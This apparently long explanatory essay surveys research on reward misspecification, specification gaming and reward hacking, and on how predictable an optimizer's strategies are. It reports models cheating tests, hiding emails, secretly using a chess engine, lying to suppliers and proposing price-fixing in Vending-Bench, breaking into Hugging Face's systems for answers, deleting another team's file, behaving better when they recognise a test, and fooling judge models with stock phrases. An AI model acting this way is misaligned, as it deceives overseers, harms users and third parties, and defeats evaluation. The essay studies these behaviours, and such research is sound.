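In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt made an early attempt to vary agents' ability systematically. They used four reinforcement-learning environments: driving some of the cars in motorway traffic, setting restrictions during a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, dosing insulin for a simulated patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, making nine proxies in all. They trained agents on a proxy, then scored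 them on both the proxy and the true reward.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) made agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or less noisy observations. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxy rewards tested.

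In the traffic environment, the true reward depended on journey times, but one proxy used average speed instead. Smaller networks let cars merge from an on-ramp. Networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the ramp, which kept the traffic behind it off the motorway. Suppose 20 cars would all slow to 24 metres per second if everyone merged. If two cars stay on the ramp and the other 18 drive at 30, the average speed is 27, so the proxy rises even though the two stopped cars never finish their journeys.

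For four of the proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of ability, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Testing only the smaller traffic networks would have given little warning, because nothing in those agents' behaviour suggested that larger ones would block the ramp.

The networks were tiny by current standards, and the flaws in the proxies were deliberate. Longer training is also just more reinforcement learning, so comparing training lengths doesn't isolate the effect of ability. For four of the nine proxies, larger networks didn't lower the true reward.

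### Eight settings and four pairs of models

Developers sometimes publish a language model both before and after reinforcement learning, which allows a more direct comparison. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested such pairs in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something nobody wanted:

| Setting | What counts as specification gaming |
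|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing the link to a rating form less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
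| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known score | Picking a wrong answer that the grader will reportedly reward |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Picking a harmful action because it earns a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single choice proves nothing, so the researchers compared two rates. If a model leaves out the rating link in 30% of conversations with hostile customers and 10% of those with friendly ones, its score is the difference, 20%. They made many of the exploits easy to carry out so that even a weak model's results would indicate something about its inclinations.

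All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The paired comparison tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version gamed the specification more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that started at 10% would end up between 13% and 27%. OLMo 3 had the smallest increase, and its earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's rate rose by 56% between V3 and R1, and Thaman's results on office tasks also suggest an increase for a close relative of R1.

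Across the models, the increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All these models were trained on mathematics and code, so the behavior may be strongest on tasks that resemble their training.

Greater ability explains some of the increase. The earlier versions had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, which limited their chances to cheat there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the leading models' gaming comes from exploits that earned a reward during training and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

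Another of their experiments varied how long a model reasoned before acting, which comes closer to varying ability alone because the model's parameters stay the same. All six models they tried gamed the specification more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But extra reasoning reduced each model's gaming in at least one setting. In the sales setting, for instance, the Claude models cheated less when they reasoned longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. Extra reasoning apparently gives a model time both to find an exploit and to decide against using it.

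### Telling a model what you meant

Some of these failures might come from models not knowing what people wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that ruled out the exploit in each setting. The rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding settings.

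Giving models a way out of impossible tasks, such as permission to skip them, sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models. Among the other models tested, gaming stayed the same or rose slightly.

As the researchers point out, real designers can't write such precise prohibitions because they don't know every exploit in advance. Kouremetis (2026) found a similar problem in *Every Model Cheats*, which tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. A strict warning with a list of forbidden behaviours cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

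In an experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), defining one phrase in the task changed a model's strategy. Hoang asked a version of OpenAI's Astra to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as what it can work out by its own thinking. Astra played five more games without the engine and lost.

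Five games is a small number, but a split this clean would happen by chance about once in 53,000 times if the definition had made no difference. The original behaviour is harder to classify. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, although that doesn't explain why it never mentioned the engine in its final report.

### Early and late in one training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training, so differences between the stages can't come from training the model to respect intentions.

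The researchers wanted to know whether the model was doing what people wanted or what its grader rewarded. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, and as long as it rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave identically. So the researchers set the two against each other. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure, which for this example is:

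grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the copies used comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 40 points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

The gap grew from the early stages to the late ones, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 tests. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, and those gaps changed comparatively little. If the later versions had simply been better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have widened too.

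In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

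The main finding is that the gap grew, and it comes from one run of one model. The individual percentages aren't natural rates of promise-breaking, because at the early stage both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its previous level, perhaps because reading about honesty made it more prominent.

Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking, which differs from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards by habitually skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone will score it, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly if it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour. Someone who knew what the late version believed about its grader could have predicted its promise-keeping better than the early version's, but knowing only what the developers wanted would have led to poor predictions.

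### The newest models cheat less

Tests published in December 2026 suggest that ability and reinforcement learning alone don't determine how often models cheat. If they did, the latest models would cheat most, and the tests found nearly the opposite. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

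| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. The estimates are rough, but even the top of the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) is well below the 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. So a developer can release a better model that cheats less. The figures don't show what caused the drop, because several things change between releases and Gray Swan can test only the finished models.

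Other tests of recent models look less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested in July 2026 cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In November, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 had the lowest cheating rate, at about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, although the two tied on Gray Swan's benchmark. But peralice tentatively judged that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating at first looked like errors by the grader. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

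The same post raises the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. In one environment built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment with an obvious trap.

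Anthropic's audits suggest that the issue is wider than one trap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These percentages don't measure whether the choices became better or worse. But a model that notices tests more often could have a lower exploit rate on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

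Training against cheating may have a similar effect. A developer can have a monitor read the model's attempts during training and penalize the cheats it detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Training would then mostly remove the cheats that somebody had thought to look for.

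A low rate of cheating among agents working alone may not last when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

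### A bank balance as the objective

Most of these tests contain loopholes that somebody planned or at least knew how to recognize. Vending-Bench gives an agent a simple goal in a setting with many more possibilities. In the original version, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. The score is the business's net worth, while a later version, Vending-Bench 2, uses the bank balance after a simulated year.

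The early models' strangest behaviour came from failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but in one run it wrongly concluded that the business had closed, saw the daily fee still leaving its account, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Few people would have predicted this behaviour, but it earned nothing, so it doesn't count as an unexpected strategy in the sense used here.

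By February 2026, the odd behaviour had become profitable. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and the model finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send the money. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it proposed price-fixing to its rivals and steered them towards expensive suppliers.

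These strategies are unwelcome, but they may not be very surprising. Price-fixing and lying to suppliers are familiar kinds of business misconduct, and telling a model to do whatever it takes practically encourages them. An informed observer with ten guesses might well have listed both. Andon Labs also thought the model might have known it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent far more than its rivals on capacity for ten months and then switched sharply to making a profit, a legitimate strategy that human companies also use.

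As ability increased across these models, useless oddities gave way to effective strategies that people already knew from business. This is weak evidence that ability increases surprise, and somebody again chose which examples to describe.

### More options and a better grasp of the intention

More capable optimizers can carry out strategies that weaker ones cannot. Pan and colleagues' small networks never blocked the ramp. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models, while being scored on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. Hu and colleagues write that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

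A more capable language model is also better at inferring what the designer meant. The only information Sims's evolved robots had about his wishes was a number, but a modern agent asked for faster code can infer that the program should still work. This removes many of the classic loopholes, provided that the model acts on what it understands. In an example that Højmark and colleagues acknowledge they hand-picked, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number but also saw a stray note saying that a grader rewarded even ones. The model recognized the conflict and answered 4. Understanding the request didn't help because nothing in that training run had taught the model to prioritize it.

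The two tendencies can also affect exploits and surprises differently. Suppose a weak agent is able to use 2 loopholes in a task and a strong agent is able to use 30. The designer has listed both of the weak agent's loopholes but only 10 of the strong agent's. The strong agent respects the designer's intentions much more, so it is far less likely to use any particular loophole:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
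|---|---|---|
| Loopholes within reach | 2 | 30 |
| Loopholes the designer didn't list | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of using each one | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of using at least one | 19% | 14% |
| Chance of using at least one unlisted loophole | 0% | 10% |

The strong agent cheats less often but surprises its designer more. If better training cut its chance of using each loophole to 0.1%, the last figure would fall to 2%. Surprises therefore become rarer only if training makes a model less likely to use each loophole faster than greater ability lets it exploit new ones. Gray Swan's results suggest that some developers have recently made good progress on the training side. Nobody has measured how quickly greater ability adds loopholes, and a benchmark of known cheats can't measure it.

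An agent that fully follows its designer's intentions has no reason to avoid a valid method just because nobody expected it, and a more capable agent can find more such methods. Even if exploits disappeared, people might still be surprised by how capable systems solve problems.

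## How far a strategy can be predicted in advance

A chess player who faces a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explains why in two essays from 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. Anyone who could predict all of the grandmaster's moves could play just as well, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport with a friend who knows the city. The passenger can't guess the turns but expects to arrive.

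The idea goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that an author could write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than the author. When Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

The forecast works in chess because players have a record. The Elo rating system turns past results into an expected score for the next game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

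E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 0.91 per game, but the formula contains no information about moves.

Individual moves can be fairly predictable even when the complete strategy isn't. AlphaGo's first network, which imitated human Go experts, picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time, although it played well below expert level by itself. If it had the same independent chance on each of 40 moves, it would get the whole sequence right about once in six billion games.

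Forecasts of the result sometimes fail as well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the program. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo blundered. KataGo's rating came from games against ordinary opponents, so the rating was a poor guide to results against an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

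In Hoang's chess experiment, an observer who knew how Astra plays unaided would have wrongly bet against it, because it secretly used a chess engine. To predict the result, the observer would have needed to know what Astra could access besides the board.

An optimizer can also score highly without producing the result people want. Someone could have correctly predicted that the CoastRunners agent would collect a lot of points and still have wrongly expected it to finish the race. Some optimizers don't score well, like the searches that got stuck in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Yudkowsky's argument is sound for an optimizer with a good record on similar problems, but not for optimizers in general.

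### Aims that serve many goals

A forecaster may be able to predict some of the intermediate steps of a strategy. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. For example, more computers would help both an agent that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems, and neither could pursue its goal if somebody switched it off.

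Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example with the same logic, an agent chooses between two doors and then stays forever in whichever room it picks. The left door leads to one room and the right door to three, and each of the four rooms has a different reward. Of the 24 ways to assign those rewards to the rooms, 18 put the best one behind the right door. An agent that always picks the best room therefore goes right in three-quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are. Being switched off resembles the left door because it leaves the agent with one possible outcome instead of many.

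The general theorem guarantees less than three-quarters. It says that for any reward function, at least half of the versions that one gets by shuffling its values among the situations favour the choice that keeps more options open. It needs several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the reward depends on the situation.
- The agent acts optimally.
- The agent gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.
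- The larger set of options contains something like a copy of the smaller set.

The optimality condition is hard to meet for the searches discussed here, which test a tiny fraction of the possible candidates. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed it to cover any decision-maker whose parameters can be changed to direct it toward different outcomes. But designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. If a designer rewards the agent for being in the left-hand room, it goes left every time, and knowing that most of the shuffled rewards would have sent it right doesn't help predict that.

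J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), which used decision theory to examine an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave more choices later, leave less to chance, and keep its desires as they are. But Gallow found no comparable bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

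The list would have been useless for predicting most of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection. A tower that falls over isn't pursuing anything, and it has nothing to acquire during a ten-second trial. The list fits some newer cases better. The hiders in Baker and colleagues' game took control of ramps and boxes, though the game contained little else to control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test, and someone who expected capable agents to seek access to useful resources would have been broadly right. But they would have had no particular reason to predict that the target would be Hugging Face or that the models would use the specific weakness they did.

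### How far the true reward will fall

More precise forecasts usually start from measurements. The best-known early ones come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training optimizes a proxy too strongly. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Measuring how much overoptimization worsens the answers normally requires asking people repeatedly. Gao and colleagues instead used one large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized against the small ones, and used the large one's scores as the true reward.

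They measured optimization by how far the model's answers had drifted from where they began. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability. Writing d for its square root, they found that two short formulas fitted the true reward R:

R = d(α − βd) when the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the best proxy score

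R = d(α − β log d) when reinforcement learning changes the model

Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. When the system picks the best of n answers, the peak is at d = α/2β and the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when the system chooses among about 147 answers. Choosing among 22,000 raises the proxy score further but lowers the true reward to 0.75.

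Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the test to 60,000. α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the small reward models. So a developer could use a few low-compute experiments to estimate how much optimization a larger reward model could undergo before the true reward began to drop.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. But in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that the drift may not predict the true reward if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. A model can then reach any proxy score while hardly drifting and without improving the true reward. The errors of the reward models they examined seemed less extreme than that. In Pan and colleagues' experiments,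 the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly as agents became more capable, and a smooth curve fitted to the weaker agents would not have predicted this.

Changes in a model's parameters during training can be just as regular. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main part of the change follows a straight line. Extrapolating from a short early stretch of training retained more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster.

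None of these curves shows which strategy an optimizer will find. A designer could use Gao and colleagues' formula to predict that the robot's true reward will halve and still not know whether the robot will slide on its belly or fall.

### When hacking will take over

It is hard to predict when a model will start reward hacking most of the time, even from how often it hacks before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that models with a higher starting rate sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The same starting model could also behave very differently depending on the order of its training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem.

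Deng and colleagues trained models to solve programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. In the main version, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not show it the function. A model could earn full reward either by solving the problem correctly or by writing its own run_tests() that approved anything. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

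SimHack predicts the onset without training the model. It ignores the model's billions of parameters and keeps only three probabilities for each problem: that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. A simulated run goes like this:

1. Estimate the three probabilities for every problem by sampling the untrained model.
2. Pick the problems that the planned training would use at this step, and draw random outcomes for the planned number of attempts.
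3. Update the probabilities for all the problems, including those that didn't come up, and go back to step 2.

In simplified form, the update is

new tendency ∝ α × old tendency + β

where α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem, and β adds an influence from outcomes on other problems. Both depend on which attempts happened to earn rewards in that step. Deng and colleagues estimated these influences from ten real training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated eight training plans for a model with 4 billion parameters, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs of every plan.

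The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, so for a plan whose hacking typically took over at step 100, a typical prediction would be step 89 or 111. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that SimHack put the eight plans in the right order. For comparison, using five real runs of each plan to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The real runs were less accurate than the simulation because onset varied a lot between runs of the same plan, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the median.

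Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. Four orders that did well in simulation delayed the onset of hacking in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with the hack.

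SimHack forecasts when a hack will spread, but only for hacks that its users can already recognize. Someone had to build the loophole, write a detector for it and label the attempts in the reference runs. The new plans also used problems from the same pool as those runs.

### A signal about 40 steps ahead

Another method is to monitor a model during training for signs that it will soon start hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The setup had three known loopholes. In one, the program returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, so every comparison succeeds.

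At each stage, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of hacked solutions and asked whether each one really solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why a bad solution would pass if it did. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The score, which the researchers call PRIME after the paper's title, is the share of hacked solutions for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

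The three abilities appeared in that order, and hacking came last. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, while hacking reached a lasting 25% of attempts near step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking in a way that the current hack rate alone did not. Among models hacking in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with a high score reached 37% 20 steps later. Models that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score reached only 25%.

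Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though they say the order of events was the same with nearby values. A developer with a different model therefore couldn't count on the 40 steps of warning seen in these runs.

A bigger limitation is that the PRIME score barely responded when the reward changed partway through. When the researchers switched to an accurate reward, hacking fell from 40% of attempts to 3%, but the score stayed at around 0.73, so anyone relying on it alone would have wrongly kept predicting widespread hacking. When the researchers restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score therefore seems to measure whether a model could hack, and predicting whether it will also requires knowing what the reward will be.

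In a further test, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking moved to whichever one remained open, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model's answers about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began using it more. This comes closer to predicting a particular strategy, although the researchers had chosen the three candidate loopholes themselves.

### Which loophole comes first

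*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tried to predict, before training began, which exploit a model would find first. The model answered mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Some such judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

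A judge may have a dozen of these flaws. To predict which one a model will learn to exploit during training, Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the untrained model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Both rates can be measured in advance. Multiplying the result by the number of responses per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step at the start of training.

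Suppose each step has 256 responses, as in their experiments. In 2% of them, the model claims to have checked the answer with advanced algorithms, and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. In another 0.5%, it writes that the answer is correct and provable, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time.

256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step

256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2 rewards per step

The judge is more likely to wrongly reward the claim of a proof, but the claim about algorithms accumulates rewards more than twice as fast, so exposure predicts that the claim about algorithms will become common first. This reasoning is close to Schaper and Louis's point about RNA, since training can't reinforce a pattern before the model produces it.

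On its own, the model produced any of the 14 patterns the researchers looked for in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore first trained it on 2,000 example answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with answers containing the patterns. They varied how often each pattern appeared, then carried out 36 main training runs with seven judges. Exploitation developed in 12 of these runs. In another six runs, they planted only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and in four more they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern to increase sharply.

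| Prediction based on | Main runs with an exploit (12) | Runs with two patterns (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| How often the model produces it | 2 | 4 | not reported |

This is the most specific successful forecast of a strategy so far in the literature on language models, and the researchers recorded their predictions for the last two columns before training. But they picked those runs so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler measures, which makes the simpler measures look worse than they would on average. The 12 successes in the main runs are not fully independent, because those runs all began from one of three starting models. Even if they were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

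The judge's acceptance rate, a simpler measure than exposure, was nearly as good at distinguishing exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the acceptance rate does so 93.7% of the time. Someone who only wants a list of dangerous flaws to fix might do well enough by testing the judge.

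Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would take hold. In the main runs, patterns had been rewarded 234 to 804 times by that point, and doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach it. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation took hold at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, still within the range the researchers had written down.

### Where exposure fails

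On easy problems, exposure was wrong about whether anything would happen at all. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat there, while on hard problems exploitation sometimes took hold at about 2. The explanation lies in the training method, which has the model answer each question eight times and reinforces an answer according to how much better it did than the others. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, an accepted answer gets a boost of

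√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

A trick gains little when most honest answers get the same reward. Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, where the boost was 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, where it was 0.7.

The comparison with other answers also explains the one wrong prediction in the table. The judge accepted 30% of the answers that followed the pattern exposure had favoured, barely more than the 26% it accepted across all the model's answers. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage for training to reinforce.

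Exposure also doesn't predict which exploit comes second. In three of the four runs that resembled the worked example, a second pattern replaced the first, although its exposure at the start had been only 0.89 to 1.46. Early on, both patterns do better than the average answer, and the more frequent one gets ahead. Once nearly every response claims to have used advanced algorithms, though, the judge accepts the average answer 61% of the time. The second pattern, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, still beats that average, but the first no longer does. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the second pattern by then, and the first one stayed.

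Lyu and colleagues worked with one small model, of 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They note that larger models may find patterns outside their 14 families. For the question of surprise, this possibility matters more than the model's size, because exposure only ranks listed patterns and can't identify a strategy that nobody listed. A designer could extend the list by reading samples from the untrained model, but these, like random samples of a search space, would mostly miss the rare patterns.

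### Behaviours that nobody rewarded

The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour, whether or not it is an exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its version from population genetics, combining how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much better than average it scores. If a behaviour's odds grow by 5% with every batch, it needs about 94 batches to go from 1% of responses to half, or about 45 if it starts at 10%.

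Using this approach, the Beam researchers predicted how much reward each part of their objective would gain over 318 training runs, after adjusting a single constant to fit one run. They also predicted how much changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. The starting model alone was informative, but a behaviour's frequency could change dramatically during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the starting point strongly influences what training amplifies.

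A behaviour can even spread without earning anything. Suppose 40% of a model's answers use headings. The reward ignores headings and pays only for correct answers, but answers with headings are correct 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time. If training copied answers in proportion to their reward, the share with headings would become

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.5

Headings go from 40% to 50% of answers only because they accompany something that is rewarded. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which in its simplest form sets the change in a trait equal to its covariance with reproductive success, divided by average success. Here that is 0.048/0.48, or 10 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea in a small artificial example. A trait that was not part of the reward rose when it was positively correlated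 with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. If no answer had the trait at the start, it couldn't change.

This could explain some oddities in trained models after the fact. A developer could also use it to forecast others, but would first have to think of measuring headings.

Chance also limits how far a strategy can be predicted. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and learned from those ratings. Zhong ran it 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models included one that wrote about its love for the universe, one that wrote like a party loyalist, one that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one that wrote that its own draft deserved full marks. The reward had no criteria, so it constrained the model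 very little, and most objectives would produce more similar runs. Still, someone who knew the starting model, the prompts and the reward perfectly could not have predicted which personality the next run would produce.

### What varied training favours

Predicting the general kind of strategy may be more realistic than predicting the exact one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) offers a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework on several models and training set-ups. One of the framework's predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments over those that work in only one.

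Suppose, for example, that a model trains for 1,000 batches, and a strategy becomes 1% more common with each batch in which it earns reward. The model has a habit that works in only one environment, such as always sorting a list first. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, which starts a thousand times rarer but earns reward in every environment.

| | One environment | Ten environments |
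|---|---|---|
| Batches that reinforce each local habit | 1,000 | 100 |
| Growth of each local habit | 21,000-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Batches that reinforce the general strategy | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Growth of the general strategy | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold |
| More common at the end | Local habit, by 1,000 to 1 | General strategy, by about 8 to 1 |

Both columns have the same amount of training. Varied training is split among the local habits, each of which helps in only one place, but all of it reinforces the general strategy.

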